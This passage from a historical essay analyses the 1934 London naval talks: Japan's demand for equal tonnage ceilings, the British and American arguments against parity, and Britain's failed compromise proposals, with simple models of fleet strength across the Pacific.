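| 315,000 | No change | Scrap 210,000 tons (6 ships) |
| 157,500 | Scrap 157,500 tons (4.5 ships) | Scrap 367,500 tons (10.5 ships) |

Japan gains 210,000 tons relative to both Britain and the United States in every row. With a higher ceiling, more of this gain comes from Japanese building and less from British and American scrapping. A later American account on the online archive ibiblio described the plan as a change in the ratio from 5-5-3 to either "3-3-3 or 5-5-5".

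The lowest ceiling in the table comes from a remark by Ambassador Saito. When he delivered Japan's notice on 29 December, he said Japan would discard half its navy if the three countries adopted a "common maximum limit", according to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty Denounced*. For capital ships, that would have cut Japan's allowance by 50 percent and the other two countries' allowances by 70 percent.

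These are changes in the tonnage the Washington Treaty permitted. The fleets of 1934 were somewhat smaller than that because the London Treaty had removed nine capital ships, so a ceiling of 525,000 tons would have given even the British and Americans some room to build.

Japan's plan covered whole fleets. With the 1930 limits included, Japan's total allowance was 763,050 tons, against 1,186,200 for the United States and 1,201,700 for Britain. A common ceiling at Japan's level would have cut the American allowance by 423,150 tons and the British by 438,650, more than a third of each. If Grew was right that the United States would still be about 175,000 tons short of its limits after the 1933 programme, it would have had to scrap about 248,000 tons of ships and give up plans to build the rest.

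### Equality, growth or reduction

A common upper limit could mean simply an equal legal right to build, whether or not Japan used it. It could also mean a ceiling well above Japan's existing fleet, which would give Japan room to catch up, or one low enough to force Britain and the United States to scrap ships.

Japan was asking for reductions as well as an equal ceiling, though its proposal is often described as a demand for room to grow. Contemporary reports encouraged that description. An October headline in New Zealand read "Japan's demand for higher ratio", and Simon told the House of Commons that each power would be able to "build up to" the limit. His description was legally correct but left out the reductions.

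Japan insisted most firmly on equal rights. In London, Yamamoto told reporters that his plan would replace the ratios with "global tonnage" and that all the countries should have equal rights, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Naval Parleys* (1934). A month later the delegation denied rumours that it would accept a ratio of 5-4-4, with Britain ahead and Japan level with the United States. If Britain had kept 525,000 tons of capital ships, this ratio would have given Japan 420,000, an increase of 105,000 tons. Japan would have had good reason to consider this if it had cared only about enlarging its fleet, but the delegation said that Japan opposed the ratio system in any form.

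Japanese officials said they wanted a low common ceiling. The Foreign Ministry spokesman had announced in August that the new scheme was meant to curtail armaments, the Auckland Star reported. A Foreign Ministry statement of 29 December said that the limit should be "the lowest one possible", and Osumi told Jones that the three powers should set it as low as they could. In the note accompanying its formal notice, printed in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Japan described its basic policy as an end to the ratios together with the abolition or "utmost limitation" of aggressive warships, and denied any intention of "naval aggrandisement". Matsudaira assured the British that Japan would not build up to the common limit.

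The clearest statements about a low ceiling date from December 1934 and later, when Japan was about to end the Washington Treaty or had already done so and wanted to be seen as the side favouring disarmament. But the idea predated those statements. On 20 October, before the talks with Japan began, the Otago Daily Times reported a belief that Japan hoped to end its naval inferiority by having the British and American fleets reduced.

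Foreign Minister Hirota's version was different. Besides the freeze on total tonnage that he had suggested to Neville in September, he wanted smaller ships to replace old capital ships, perhaps as these became obsolete. If the powers agreed on a freeze, he hoped they would gradually reduce their navies until, as Neville reported, no country had more than it needed to prevent successful attacks on its coast. This was equality of security, and it might well have given the United States and the British Empire larger navies than Japan because their coasts were far longer. Admiral Yamamoto, who wanted equality of tonnage, ruled out such a difference in October, saying that the plan would apply regardless of the length of a country's coastline or sea routes.

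It is harder to tell whether the navy would have accepted a low ceiling if the others had offered one. Japan risked little by asking for deep cuts if it expected a refusal. Two weeks before the talks, the Washington columnist Paul Mallon wrote in *The Naval Talks* that Roosevelt's naval experts had heard that Japan would take the lead on disarmament with an offer the United States could not possibly accept. His details were wrong, or at least out of date. He expected battleships of about 25,000 tons and a freeze on smaller warships, in which Japan was nearly at its limits while Britain and the United States were about 100,000 tons short. By 25 October the State Department took the publicity Japan was giving its case as a sign that it was preparing to walk out and blame the others.

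Before the talks, Matsudaira had told Simon that the question of ending the Washington Treaty would arise only if they failed to reach an agreement. On 29 October, according to the State Department's list of telegrams, he told the Americans that Japan would definitely give notice to end the treaty before the end of the year. Saito said in Philadelphia that Japan would do so whatever happened in London. Britain and the United States therefore could not have kept the old treaty by agreeing to discuss a lower ceiling. Japan's offer of reductions may still have been sincere, since it could end the old treaty and sign a new one before the limits lapsed in 1936.

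### Distance and the right to feel secure

Japan's public argument began with a security principle that English accounts usually call non-menace and non-aggression. Yamamoto explained it as giving each country the minimum of arms it needed to defend itself without menacing anyone else. In its December statement, the Foreign Ministry similarly said that a treaty should make it difficult for any power to attack another and easy for each to defend itself.

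Japanese officials said that the ratio Japan had accepted in 1922 no longer achieved this because technology had changed. The December statement cited the "extraordinary development" of warships, aircraft and other weapons, and Osumi referred to the greater mobility of modern fleets. If newer ships could cross the Pacific and arrive in better condition, distance protected Japan less than it had in 1922, while Japan's share of the tonnage stayed the same.

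A simple model shows how far the argument goes. Suppose that a fleet crossing the Pacific arrives with a fraction f of its ships fit to fight, that the defender has all of its own, and that the side with more ships wins. Let r be Japan's strength divided by America's. An American attack fails if r is at least f, and a Japanese attack fails if r is no more than 1/f. Both countries are therefore safe from each other when

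f ≤ r ≤ 1/f.

If the crossing costs the attacker 40 percent of its fleet, f is 0.6 and Japan is just safe at the old ratio. If better ships reduce the loss to 30 percent, Japan needs 70 percent of American strength, and if they reduce it to 20 percent, Japan needs 80 percent. The range of safe ratios narrows towards 1 as f rises, so on these assumptions equality is the only ratio that stays safe however new technology changes f.

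This argument is stronger than Japan's critics usually allowed, but it assumes that the two countries faced each other across an empty ocean. The Philippines, Guam, China and the British and Dutch colonies all lay much closer to Japan than to California. If the fleets were equal and the United States sent ten ships to defend the Philippines, a 20 percent loss on the way would leave eight to face ten Japanese ships. By Lanchester's square law, Japan would win with six ships left. Equal fleets would therefore have protected both homelands but given Japan command of the waters between them. The model also leaves out Britain, which could not send its whole navy to the Pacific without exposing itself in Europe.

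The officials also did not show that distance had lost enough of its defensive value to justify parity rather than the 70 percent that the navy had wanted for decades. The effect of technical improvements was one of the two main subjects when the American and Japanese delegations met on 31 October, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Better aircraft and submarines helped a fleet advance, but they could also help a defender find and attack it. Admiral Suetsugu Nobumasa, a leader of the Fleet faction, said in a Japanese newspaper that Japan's position made an effective blockade impossible and that the country was easy to defend. Jones asked Osumi why, in that case, Japan needed a navy as large as America's. Osumi declined to comment, saying that newspapers sometimes misquoted people.

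Ambassador Saito responded differently to the common claim that Japan already had equality of defence in its home waters. He told an audience in Philadelphia that this claim assumed the American navy would fight in the western Pacific, but never that the Japanese navy would fight in the eastern Pacific. This was a reasonable complaint about unequal rights, but it fitted poorly with the argument that Japan wanted a purely defensive navy, because the eastern Pacific was America's side of the ocean.

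The other part of Japan's public case was prestige. The December statement said that the inferior ratio harmed national prestige and would be a source of "permanent and profound" discontent. A low ceiling with a ratio could have saved Japan as much money as a low ceiling without one, but it would not have removed this grievance. Osumi also promised that a low limit would lighten the financial burden on all peoples. But when Jones asked whether Japan's own finances would force it to cut naval spending, he replied that a minimum of defence was absolute.

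### Offensive and defensive ships

The World War II Multimedia Database's *American and Japanese Delegates to the Preliminary Talks* names battleships and aircraft carriers as the main "offensive" weapons that Japan wanted to reduce. Japanese planners also classed heavy cruisers as offensive, and they treated submarines and destroyers as defensive.

Japan had made a similar distinction at an earlier disarmament conference in Geneva. TIME's *Japanese Plan* sets out the terms that Vice Admiral Nagano Osami took there. They would have banned aircraft carriers, flying-off decks on capital ships and naval guns above 14 inches, and reduced the maximum size of every type of surface warship. Nagano considered carriers the most offensive ships because their aircraft could attack targets far inland. His plan also required countries to scrap long-range cruising submarines but let them keep short-range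 ones for coastal defence. This would have hurt Japan's war plan, which relied on submarines to attack the American fleet far from home. The Foreign Ministry's statement of December 1934 did not mention submarines.

The classification favoured Japan because the Americans would have needed the "offensive" ships to cross the Pacific. With no major base beyond Hawaii, an American fleet had to bring its own air cover on carriers, while Japan could fly aircraft from land near its home waters. American battleships could survive a long advance and still fight the Japanese battle fleet. Without carriers or battleships, the Americans would have had to send cruisers and destroyers through waters where Japanese submarines, destroyers and land-based aircraft were close to their bases. TIME concluded that Nagano's proposals would leave Japan unable to strike at the West and safe from attack by it, but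 "supreme in the East" and free to operate at short range against its neighbours in Asia.

Abolishing capital ships and carriers would also have raised Japan's total from about 64 percent of the American allowance to almost exactly 70 percent, even before a common ceiling took effect, because only the classes limited in 1930 would have remained. Abolishing heavy cruisers as well would have raised it to about 75 percent. The navy could therefore have gained the ratio it had long wanted if Britain and the United States had accepted abolition but rejected the common ceiling.

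The British summary noted that it was difficult to decide which ships were offensive and which defensive. A submarine guarding the approaches to Tokyo is defensive, but the same boat on Britain's trade routes could help starve Britain, as German submarines had tried to do in the First World War. A battleship can bombard a foreign coast or protect a convoy from raiders. Range is a better guide than type, so Nagano's division of submarines made some sense, but a country with distant territories needs long-range ships to defend them.

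The United States, like Japan, wanted to ban the ships it most feared in the other's hands. Two weeks before the talks, the Washington correspondent of The Times, whose report appears in the New Zealand Herald's *Ratio System* (1934), wrote that the American navy would insist on abolishing submarines, which the Japanese would not give up. He added that Washington was convinced that Japan feared carriers more than any other warship.

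Japan's proposal would still have been a real restriction on Japan. Without carriers and battleships, its navy could have dominated the western Pacific but would have had great difficulty attacking Hawaii. In December 1941 Yamamoto's fleet attacked Pearl Harbor with aircraft from six carriers, a type of ship his delegation had called offensive. Saito told his Philadelphia audience that no one thought equality would endanger the United States or the British Empire themselves. He thought their real fear was what Japan might do in China and elsewhere in the Far East.

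## Why Britain and the United States refused equal ceilings

Ambassador Saito was largely right about what Britain and the United States feared. Their case against equal ceilings was mainly about Asia and the western Pacific, and hardly at all about an attack on California or the English coast.

Norman Davis made the American case publicly on 6 December 1934, at a lunch given by American correspondents in London. TIME quoted him as saying that the issue was whether the "equilibrium" of the Washington treaties would continue or be upset. He offered an equal percentage cut for every navy. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Bingham)* contains Roosevelt's October letter telling him to propose 20 percent below treaty tonnage, or 15, 10 or 5 percent if the others would not go that far. A 20 percent cut would have left the United States with about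 949,000 tons and Japan with about 610,000. The gap would have shrunk by about 85,000 tons, but the ratio Japan objected to would have stayed the same.

### Equal security and equal fleets

The American Secretary of State replied to Japan's notice on 29 December, the day it arrived. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) accepted that every nation was entitled to "equality of security" but rejected "equality of armament" for nations whose defensive needs differed.

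Davis made this argument most fully on 15 January 1936, at the meeting after which Japan left the London conference. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, he defined equality of security as "superiority of defense in each country's own waters". He argued that warships provided only part of that superiority, and that armies, aircraft, fortifications, distance, the shape of a coast and the position of outlying possessions mattered as much or more. An equal fleet would therefore give a country already protected by geography far more than it needed for defence.

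According to Davis, Japan's delegates accepted that geography made some countries more vulnerable than others and offered a "small quantitative adjustment" within the common limit to allow for this. The offer weakened their case, because if a country's needs could justify even a small difference in tonnage, equality no longer followed simply from sovereignty, and the dispute was then about how large the difference should be. Admiral Nagano, who led the Japanese delegation, had been less flexible in December, when he argued that no navy could safely be smaller than any other, according to the Waikato Times' *Naval Conference* (1935).

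Davis's definition raised a difficulty because the Philippines were American territory on Japan's side of the Pacific. When Claude Swanson, the Secretary of the Navy, said that the fleet must be able to protect every American overseas possession, the Japanese quickly saw that a fleet able to defend the Philippines could also attack Japan (Hall 1982, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*).

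The earlier model of a Pacific crossing can be extended to cover this. Let r again be Japan's strength divided by America's. Suppose that a fraction p of the American fleet would reach the Philippines fit to fight, that a smaller fraction q would get as far as Japan, and that the Japanese would fight at full strength in both places. The United States can defend the Philippines only if r is less than p. Japan is safe at home only if r is at least q. Both countries get what they want when

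q ≤ r < p.

If 70 percent of the American fleet would reach the Philippines and 50 percent would reach Japan, the old ratio of 0.6 is inside the range and 0.7 is just outside it. Parity is outside it whatever the losses, because no more than the whole fleet could arrive. The American case for 60 percent rather than 65 or 70 therefore depended on guesses about a voyage that no fleet had made, but the objection to parity did not. Davis gave no figures when he said that the existing strengths provided equal security "as nearly as is humanly possible".

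The objection also depended on a political choice about whether the United States should be able to fight for territory and trade on the far side of the Pacific. In his despatch of 27 December 1934, Grew wrote that the country could either gradually withdraw from the Far East or insist on its rights there. Some Americans had told him that it could live comfortably without its Asian interests and avoid the risk of war. According to press reports, a senator had recommended parity to prevent war. This was probably the best American argument for Japan's proposal, since the United States would have lost little by accepting equal fleets if it no longer meant to defend anything near Japan. Grew set the argument aside because Roosevelt's administration had already decided to stay. He wanted the United States to keep its ratio with Japan "regardless of cost", even after the treaty expired.

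Davis also argued that the common upper limit was itself a ratio, set at parity. Arithmetically, he was right, because both arrangements capped each navy's size, the Washington Treaty at 5:5:3 and the Japanese plan at 1:1:1. His argument refutes Japan's claim to be abolishing ratios, but it does not help to decide which ratio was fair. It also does not address much of the Japanese complaint, which was that a treaty named Japan as the inferior power.

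Davis had a weaker reply to the complaint about prestige. At a meeting on 31 October 1934, according to the U.S. State Department, he said that Americans found it hard to see how a smaller navy hurt national prestige, and compared the American army with the Japanese one. But no treaty with Japan kept the American army small. Hull argued more convincingly that Japan had accepted its ratio voluntarily and had given up no sovereign rights by doing so. That was true of 1922 and 1930, but he also conceded that any nation could decline to renew a treaty.

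Davis was just as firm that whether a ship was "offensive" depended entirely on how a navy used it. That claim was too sweeping, since a ship's range limits how a navy can use it.

### The bargain over bases and China

American officials regarded the ratio as one part of a larger settlement. The same treaty that held Japan to 60 percent also stopped the United States from building up its bases west of Hawaii. The Washington conference also produced the Nine-Power Treaty, in which Japan and seven other powers promised to respect China's independence and territory and to keep the "Open Door", meaning equal access for foreign trade. Davis (1937), in *Address Delivered by Norman H. Davis at the Nine-Power Conference, Brussels*, called these "interrelated agreements". TIME argued more crudely in December 1934 that Japan had received its place as the third naval power in return for leaving China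 alone, had taken Manchuria anyway, and now expected naval equality as well.

Japan tried to keep both subjects out of the naval talks, though Matsudaira was more flexible on bases. Hall records him saying on 21 November 1934 that the non-fortification clause was open to negotiation. Parity with the clause still in force would have been worse for the United States than parity alone, because the American fleet would have faced an equal navy near Japan, instead of one 60 percent of its size, and would still have had no major base there.

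The American argument about bases was therefore strong. Japan had accepted a lower ratio in exchange for the freeze and could not reasonably expect to keep the freeze after rejecting the ratio, even if Congress would never have paid for the bases.

The naval treaty did not make Japan's tonnage depend on its conduct in Manchuria. But the Americans had accepted a weak position in the western Pacific partly because Japan had promised to act with restraint there. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, they had less reason to accept that position, and parity would have weakened it further.

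Hull was careful about saying so in public. The draft statement he cabled to London, which the State Department also printed, linked Japan's notice to "other recent events". He cut the phrase before publication and referred instead to the friendly spirit of the London talks. Saito had been blunter in November, complaining that Japan tended to be treated as "a spoiled child who may run amok at any moment", according to Papers Past.

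### Britain's divided fleet

Britain had decided against parity well before Japan's delegates arrived. Atherton (1934), in *The Chargé in Great Britain (Atherton) to the Secretary of State*, reported a conversation on 29 January with Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister. MacDonald said that Britain could never allow Japan an equal ratio because Britain had to station its fleet over many waters, while Japan's was "concentrated in a narrow lane in the north Pacific".

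In the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935, Britain accepted a German navy of up to 35 percent of its own strength. If Britain has 100 units of naval strength and keeps 35 at home to match Germany, it can send 65 to the Pacific. Japan has 60 under the old ratio, which leaves Britain slightly stronger there, but 100 under parity. The table adds two other cases and applies Lanchester's square law. It assumes that every British ship sent east arrives fit to fight, which favors Britain.

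| Japan's ratio and Germany's strength | British units free for the Pacific | Japanese units | Result of a fight to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent; Germany has 35 | 65 | 60 | British win, 25 left |
| 70 percent; Germany has 35 | 65 | 70 | Japanese win, 26 left |
| Parity; Germany has 35 | 65 | 100 | Japanese win, 76 left |
| Parity; Germany has 9 | 91 | 100 | Japanese win, 41 left |

Parity already failed the test before the agreement, when the Treaty of Versailles still held Germany to 108,000 tons, about 9 percent of the British allowance (last row). The 35 percent figure was a ceiling, and Hall notes that British officials doubted Germany could reach it before 1942.

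A lower common ceiling would not have solved this problem. Germany's limit was a share of British strength, so a smaller British fleet would have meant a smaller German one. Britain would still have had only 65 percent of its ships free to face a Japanese fleet as large as its whole navy.

The Admiralty had reached a similar conclusion without the German figure. In March 1934, according to Hall, Admiral Sir Ernle Chatfield, the professional head of the Royal Navy, proposed a fleet as strong as those of Japan and the strongest European naval power combined. With Japan at 60 and Germany at 35, Britain's 100 would just meet this standard. With Japan at 100, Britain would need 135, which the common upper limit would have forbidden.

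Japan replied that naval needs were relative and that Britain could concentrate its fleet. Viscount Monsell, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister for the navy), rejected this on 15 January 1936. The United Press Association reported that he said Britain could not strip its territories of essential defences to mass its whole fleet in distant waters.

Japanese planners still had some reason to worry. If Europe was quiet, Britain could send far more than 65 units, and Japan might have to fight the United States as well. No single ratio could satisfy cautious planners on both sides, because the British assumed trouble in Europe and the Japanese assumed none.

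British ministers did not believe that Japan wanted parity with Britain for its own sake. Hall explains that they expected to face the demand anyway, because Japan could claim parity with the United States, which could concentrate its fleet in the Pacific, and the United States would insist on parity with Britain. Japan would then have to be equal to Britain too.

Britain and the United States applied the principle of equal security inconsistently. If wider responsibilities required a larger navy, Britain should have had a larger one than the United States, but the two had been equal in capital ships since 1922. MacDonald had hoped in 1930 that the Americans would build only what their own security required, and they had not. Britain accepted this because it did not expect to fight them. Chatfield's new standard left out the American navy entirely, although it was the strongest foreign navy.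 Geography was a real objection to Japanese parity, but a Japanese officer could fairly ask why the two governments did not apply the same test to each other.

Britain's best argument against a low ceiling was that it had long trade routes to protect. The number of cruisers needed to protect shipping depends heavily on the length of the routes, because a single raider may appear anywhere along them. The route from London to Wellington would have been just as long if every navy had been halved, so Britain's need for cruisers would not have fallen in proportion. The British Empire was allowed 50 cruisers, and the Admiralty wanted 70.

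Sir James Parr made this point for New Zealand at the January meeting. He said that Japan's proposal would cut the Empire's navy by about 40 percent, to below Japan's present strength, and leave almost nothing to protect his country. A 40 percent cut would have reduced the British allowance to about 721,000 tons, only some 42,000 less than Japan's allowance at the time. His comparison with Japan's present strength was a little unfair, because Japan would have had to come down to the same ceiling, but his worry about cruisers did not depend on that comparison.

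Australia's representative said that the Empire could not accept a navy only as large as that of a power with much narrower obligations. Canada, South Africa and India also opposed the plan. John Dulanty, for the Irish Free State, gave no opinion on its merits but observed that if every power could build up to the limit, his country would have the same theoretical right.

Monsell also objected that a ceiling for all navies would entitle every country, however poor, to match its neighbours, and might encourage small navies to grow. Cost would have stopped most of them, but a few larger powers were a danger to Britain, since Germany, France and Italy could all have claimed the right to build a fleet as large as the British one.

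The British Official Wireless' *Japan's Withdrawal* reported a view in conference circles that the plan must be impractical because every other participant had rejected it. Their unanimity is weak evidence of that, since the British, Americans and Dominions all had positions to lose. In a United Press Association report, a Japanese spokesman blamed the same unanimity for the breakdown.

### Why a promise not to build was not enough

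Japan answered many of these objections with Ambassador Matsudaira's assurance that it would not build the additional ships the new ceiling would allow. Hall describes this as Matsudaira's personal belief. Matsudaira could not make it a commitment because Tokyo refused any binding obligation to keep a smaller navy than Britain's or America's.

The refusal mattered because a ceiling of 525,000 tons for capital ships would have let Japan add six new battleships without breaking the treaty. The United States, already at the ceiling, could not have built any in reply unless it ended the treaty itself. If Japan really meant to stay below the limit, it could have accepted a binding lower figure without losing any ships, though it would have had to give up the formal equality it wanted.

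Because the army had acted in Manchuria without the cabinet's approval, both governments doubted whether Japanese civilians could keep such a promise. Grew warned that the armed forces remained "perfectly capable" of overriding the government, and that the United States would be foolish to rely on treaties to protect its interests. He had heard rumours that November of new plots by young officers. The British Foreign Office had considered a non-aggression pact in August and concluded that Tokyo might treat any such treaty as temporary and expendable.

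The cabinet also had less control over the navy than it had in 1930. Hall writes that new regulations in 1933 gave the chief of the Naval General Staff full responsibility for the size and composition of the fleet. In the summer of 1934 Captain Shimomura, whom the General Staff had sent abroad to discuss the coming conference, warned the American naval attaché in Tokyo that no delegate who signed the old ratio could return to Japan to live. He meant this as a reason for the United States to give way. But if Japanese politicians were too frightened of naval officers to accept a ratio, they were also unlikely to stop those officers from building up to a higher ceiling.

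Distrust of Japan was a limited argument against equal ceilings, because it applied almost as much to a treaty with a ratio. Japan's record on tonnage was also better than its record in China. According to Hall, its fleet was within the London Treaty's limits at the end of 1933, though by only 600 tons. Grew was at least consistent, because he wanted the United States to rely on ships rather than treaties. His despatch is less convincing on money. He did not see how Japan could afford parity, which suggests that it would have left much of the extra tonnage unbuilt. He concluded instead that Japan would have to compromise if the Americans held out.

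In his closing statement, Davis said that non-aggression and non-menace already existed among the naval treaties' signatories, which did not include China. But he then cited conditions in the Far East, Europe and Africa as a reason the United States could not accept any loss of relative security.

### Two refusals with different aims

The United States was prepared to let the treaties end. According to Hall, the Americans were confident that they could outbuild Japan, and preferred no treaty to one that weakened their position. If the ratio failed, they wanted Japan to take the blame, which would make new warship construction easier to defend at home. Stanley Hornbeck, who ran the State Department's Far Eastern division, wrote in March 1934 that Washington could view a cancelled conference "with equanimity".

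Britain could not accept equal ceilings because it faced Japan and Germany at once and had less money than the United States. Neville Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told his colleagues in June 1934 that the proposals for defence against both were "impossible to carry out". He wanted to postpone the plan to send a battle fleet to Singapore, where the base was still unfinished. Sir Warren Fisher, the head of the Treasury, wanted to come to terms with Japan and build without regard to the Americans, whom he called "totally unreliable". Chatfield, the First Sea Lord, replied that Japan's building followed America's, so the more the United States built, the closer Japan's fleet would come to Britain's in size. Britain therefore needed a treaty that bound both Japan and the United States, even if it never fought the Americans.

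British and American plans for a new treaty also clashed. When Davis met the British in London in June 1934, he offered renewal with a proportional cut. The British asked for 70 cruisers and, if other navies kept their submarines, another 50,000 tons of destroyers. The Americans were "greatly surprised and shocked". They thought that accepting British increases could lead to Japanese ones. The British could not understand why Davis had brought no detailed plan.

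These differences affected how each government handled the Japanese. Davis and Hull wanted Britain to join them in openly defending the ratio. The British feared that Japan would take a harder line if it saw Britain siding with the United States, and that the Americans would do the same if they suspected a revival of Britain's old alliance with Japan. MacDonald's ministers were also willing to accept a common upper limit in theory, as a symbol of equal status, if Japan agreed to building programmes that kept it well below the limit. Hull thought this kind of compromise would look like weakness throughout the Far East.

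## The British compromise that failed, November–December 1934

Sir John Simon had suggested the compromise in late summer, before Japan's delegates reached London. Hall traces it to the principle of recognising a country's "equality of status" but negotiating separately over its actual forces, which governments had already tried with Germany without much effect. Simon thought that if Britain recognised Japan's equal status at sea, Japan might declare how many ships it meant to build. The declaration would be formally voluntary, but the governments would negotiate its contents beforehand.

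Robert Craigie, who handled naval questions at the Foreign Office, took up the idea. He had used similar declarations in 1930–31 to try to settle a quarrel between France and Italy over naval parity. He thought such declarations could work with Japan only if the people running its naval policy wanted a better ratio purely for prestige. If extremists were in charge, he believed, no formula would satisfy them. Nobody in London knew for certain who controlled the policy.

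British ministers explored two other approaches first. Lord Lothian, a former junior minister and a friend of Norman Davis, went to Washington in October to argue for an Anglo-American stand against Japan, but Roosevelt was unreceptive. The British ambassador in Tokyo, Sir Robert Clive, asked Foreign Minister Hirota about a non-aggression pact. Hirota was friendly but gave no details.

On 16 October the British ministers in charge of the naval talks agreed to offer a compromise if Japan demanded parity and the Americans remained unhelpful. It would recognise every power's equal status, limit the types of new ships, and have each power separately declare its building plans. Japan's plans would have to be broadly compatible with the old ratio. When Japan demanded parity a week later, Neville Chamberlain argued that the demand was an opening bid and would soften.

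### The preamble and the middle course

Simon sounded out Matsudaira around the end of October. According to the U.S. State Department, he said that there might be a way out if Japan would be content with a face-saving formula, but that Britain would have to refuse any change in the actual position under the treaties. On 6 November he described the formula to Davis. The preamble of a new treaty would acknowledge the parties' equal sovereign rights, and the treaty would then set a maximum building programme for each, worked out at existing levels. Britain put the formula to the Japanese the next day.

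The British formula would have removed the ratio from the treaty text but kept the fleets unequal. Japan's inferiority would have shown only in the lists of ships that each navy planned to build over the next few years. Davis thought Japan would probably reject the formula.

MacDonald and Simon explained the middle course to the Americans on 14 November. It borrowed more from Japan's plan. Britain would accept a symbolic common upper limit, provided the declared programmes kept Japan well below it. It would also agree to tighter limits on individual ships. British ministers rejected dividing ships into offensive and defensive types, but they were glad to abolish heavy cruisers and willing to count light cruisers and destroyers as one category. They also hoped a non-aggression pact would make Japan more willing to limit its building.

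Britain and the United States soon attached conditions to the pact that Japan was unlikely to accept. Simon told the Japanese that Britain would not sign without the United States, and he asked whether Japan would give complete assurances about China's independence and the Open Door. Washington wanted any pact to include at least five powers, China among them, to define aggression, and to limit the use of force in another country's territory. Japan would have had great trouble reconciling those terms with its occupation of Manchuria.

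The Daily Herald published the British proposals on the day the Japanese received them. Three days later an official statement denied that Britain had made any specific and concrete proposals (*No Specific Proposals by Britain*, Papers Past). The denial was misleading, although Britain may not yet have included tonnage figures in its offer.

The leak did more harm in Washington. Craigie had denied to Davis that Britain and Japan had discussed rearranging the categories of ship. When newspapers reported the suggestions for qualitative limits, Hull assumed that Craigie had deliberately hidden them. On 12 November The Times printed an interview in which Roosevelt warned Britain not to give up American cooperation for an unlikely agreement with Japan. Hall notes that the newspaper and the Foreign Office had hurriedly rewritten parts of the interview to make it less threatening. The next day MacDonald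 publicly denied making any arrangement behind the Americans' backs.

### Matsudaira's answer

Matsudaira brought Japan's reply on 19 November. His government could not accept "nominal equality combined with a binding obligation to preserve existing ratios". He gave more detail two days later. On 23 November Simon described the conversations to Davis at the House of Commons.

In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister’s Office* (1934), Simon reports that Matsudaira said Japan would still have to give notice that year to end the Washington Treaty, but was anxious to find a way of agreeing with the other two governments. Japan would not be satisfied with "shadow without substance" and still wanted a common upper limit. Matsudaira was sure that Japan would never build up to the limit if the three governments could agree on that basis. He said that the other two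 governments' acceptance of the principle of parity would make a "tremendous difference" in Japan.

He did not think his government could accept building programmes as a contract. He did not say whether it might declare a programme without promising to keep to it, so that version of the middle course was still possible.

If the programmes were binding, a Japanese battleship beyond the agreed number would break the treaty, but if they were only declarations, Japan could change its plans whenever it liked and the other governments would have to notice in time to respond. The Washington Treaty's replacement rules allowed about three years for building a capital ship, so an honest warning would have been useful. A declaration therefore needed a firm rule about notifying other navies of new ships. When Simon asked about the existing rule, Matsudaira said he knew nothing about this technical point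 and referred him to Yamamoto.

Some of Matsudaira's other answers were more encouraging. He was quite certain that Japan would want to keep something like the non-fortification clause, though he admitted that this was not an official statement. He indicated that he had a message directly from Hirota that Japan was prepared to "continue" the four-power treaty of 1921, which had replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance. Simon wanted a promise not to end that treaty during the life of a new naval treaty, and Matsudaira interpreted the message as covering this too. He thought it would also cover what Simon called the Netherlands, meaning the Dutch East Indies.

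Matsudaira did not favour a treaty with qualitative limits alone. He said that without limits on numbers, Japan might need to remain free to choose what types of ship it built. A navy that expected others to outbuild it had an obvious reason to want to be able to build larger or more powerful ships than theirs.

He also asked Simon privately whether Japan had to end the Washington Treaty alone. Simon took this as an invitation, prompted by foreign criticism of Japan, to join in giving notice, and declined. He replied that the treaty did not require notice by the end of the year, and that the powers could replace it if they agreed on a new one. In early December the French and Italian ambassadors in Tokyo told Grew that Japan had made similar approaches to their governments, which had also declined.

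### Washington's objections

At the same meeting on 23 November, Davis explained why Washington did not want to negotiate a substitute treaty while Japan was threatening to end the existing one. The limits would last for two years after Japan gave notice, so there was no need to hurry. He said that if the Japanese delegates took home even a small concession, the militarists could claim both to have got rid of a treaty they disliked and to have won a diplomatic victory. If they went home "with nothing in their pockets", Japan might later negotiate on a different basis.

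Craigie thought this would weaken the moderates in Tokyo. He believed their best argument was that a complete break would drive Britain and the United States together, and they could use it only while there was no sign of a common front against Japan. MacDonald thought the Japanese needed no concessions, only a demonstration that Yamamoto had stood his ground to the end. He wanted a written statement of Japan's intentions in the Pacific before he gave up.

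Both governments were guessing about Japanese politics, and both were thinking of opinion at home. American newspapers were implying that Davis was staying in London to make concessions, with Britain as mediator. MacDonald's government had to convince the British public that it had given Japan every reasonable chance. Simon wanted to be sure that nobody could blame Britain for "bringing the house down".

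Davis had been willing to let the British try. According to Hall, Davis expected Japan to reject any compromise that met British requirements, after which Britain would side with the United States. Hull feared that Britain and Japan might agree. He thought Japan would use any agreement with Britain, however negative in form, as evidence throughout the Far East that their old partnership had resumed.

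According to the World War II Multimedia Database, Davis and Admiral William Standley, who was chief of naval operations and the delegation's naval expert, asked permission to discuss qualitative limits alone, which they thought were better than no agreement. Hull also refused this, saying that immediate new talks would have "a terrible psychological effect".

He wanted the talks to fail without the United States appearing to end them. According to the State Department's summaries of its telegrams, he told Davis on 15 November that any move to suspend the talks should come from the British or the Japanese. A week later he wrote that exploring the middle course further had no practical value, but that Davis should avoid definitely rejecting it. On 1 December he asked whether the British could respond to some new Japanese proposals, so that the United States would not seem to be opposing them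 alone. Roosevelt was more patient. He wrote on 7 December that the talks would be worth continuing until the end of the month if necessary, because Japan would then bear the responsibility for ending the treaty.

The British cabinet had decided on 21 November that a breakdown at that point would be "disastrous". Sympathy for Japan had weakened, partly because of a proposed oil monopoly in Manchuria and new rules forcing foreign oil companies to hold reserves for the Japanese armed forces. But MacDonald still wanted time. According to Hall, he reminded Davis that reviving the alliance with Japan would be "the simplest thing in the world". The American record of their meeting on the 23rd omits this remark but includes Davis's opinion that Britain needed American cooperation more than the United States needed Britain's.

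Publicly, the meeting ended in harmony. Papers Past's *Worth Continuing* reported that both delegations thought it worthwhile to go on.

### A slower rise to parity

On 27 November the British ministers in charge of the talks prepared a more generous offer, which became known as the "sloping line". Chamberlain took the lead, despite opposition from the Admiralty. He wanted Japan to postpone its naval expansion for about six years while Britain built an air force and army strong enough to deter Germany. After that, Britain would be better able to deal with a larger Japanese fleet, or relations might have improved enough that the fleet would not matter.

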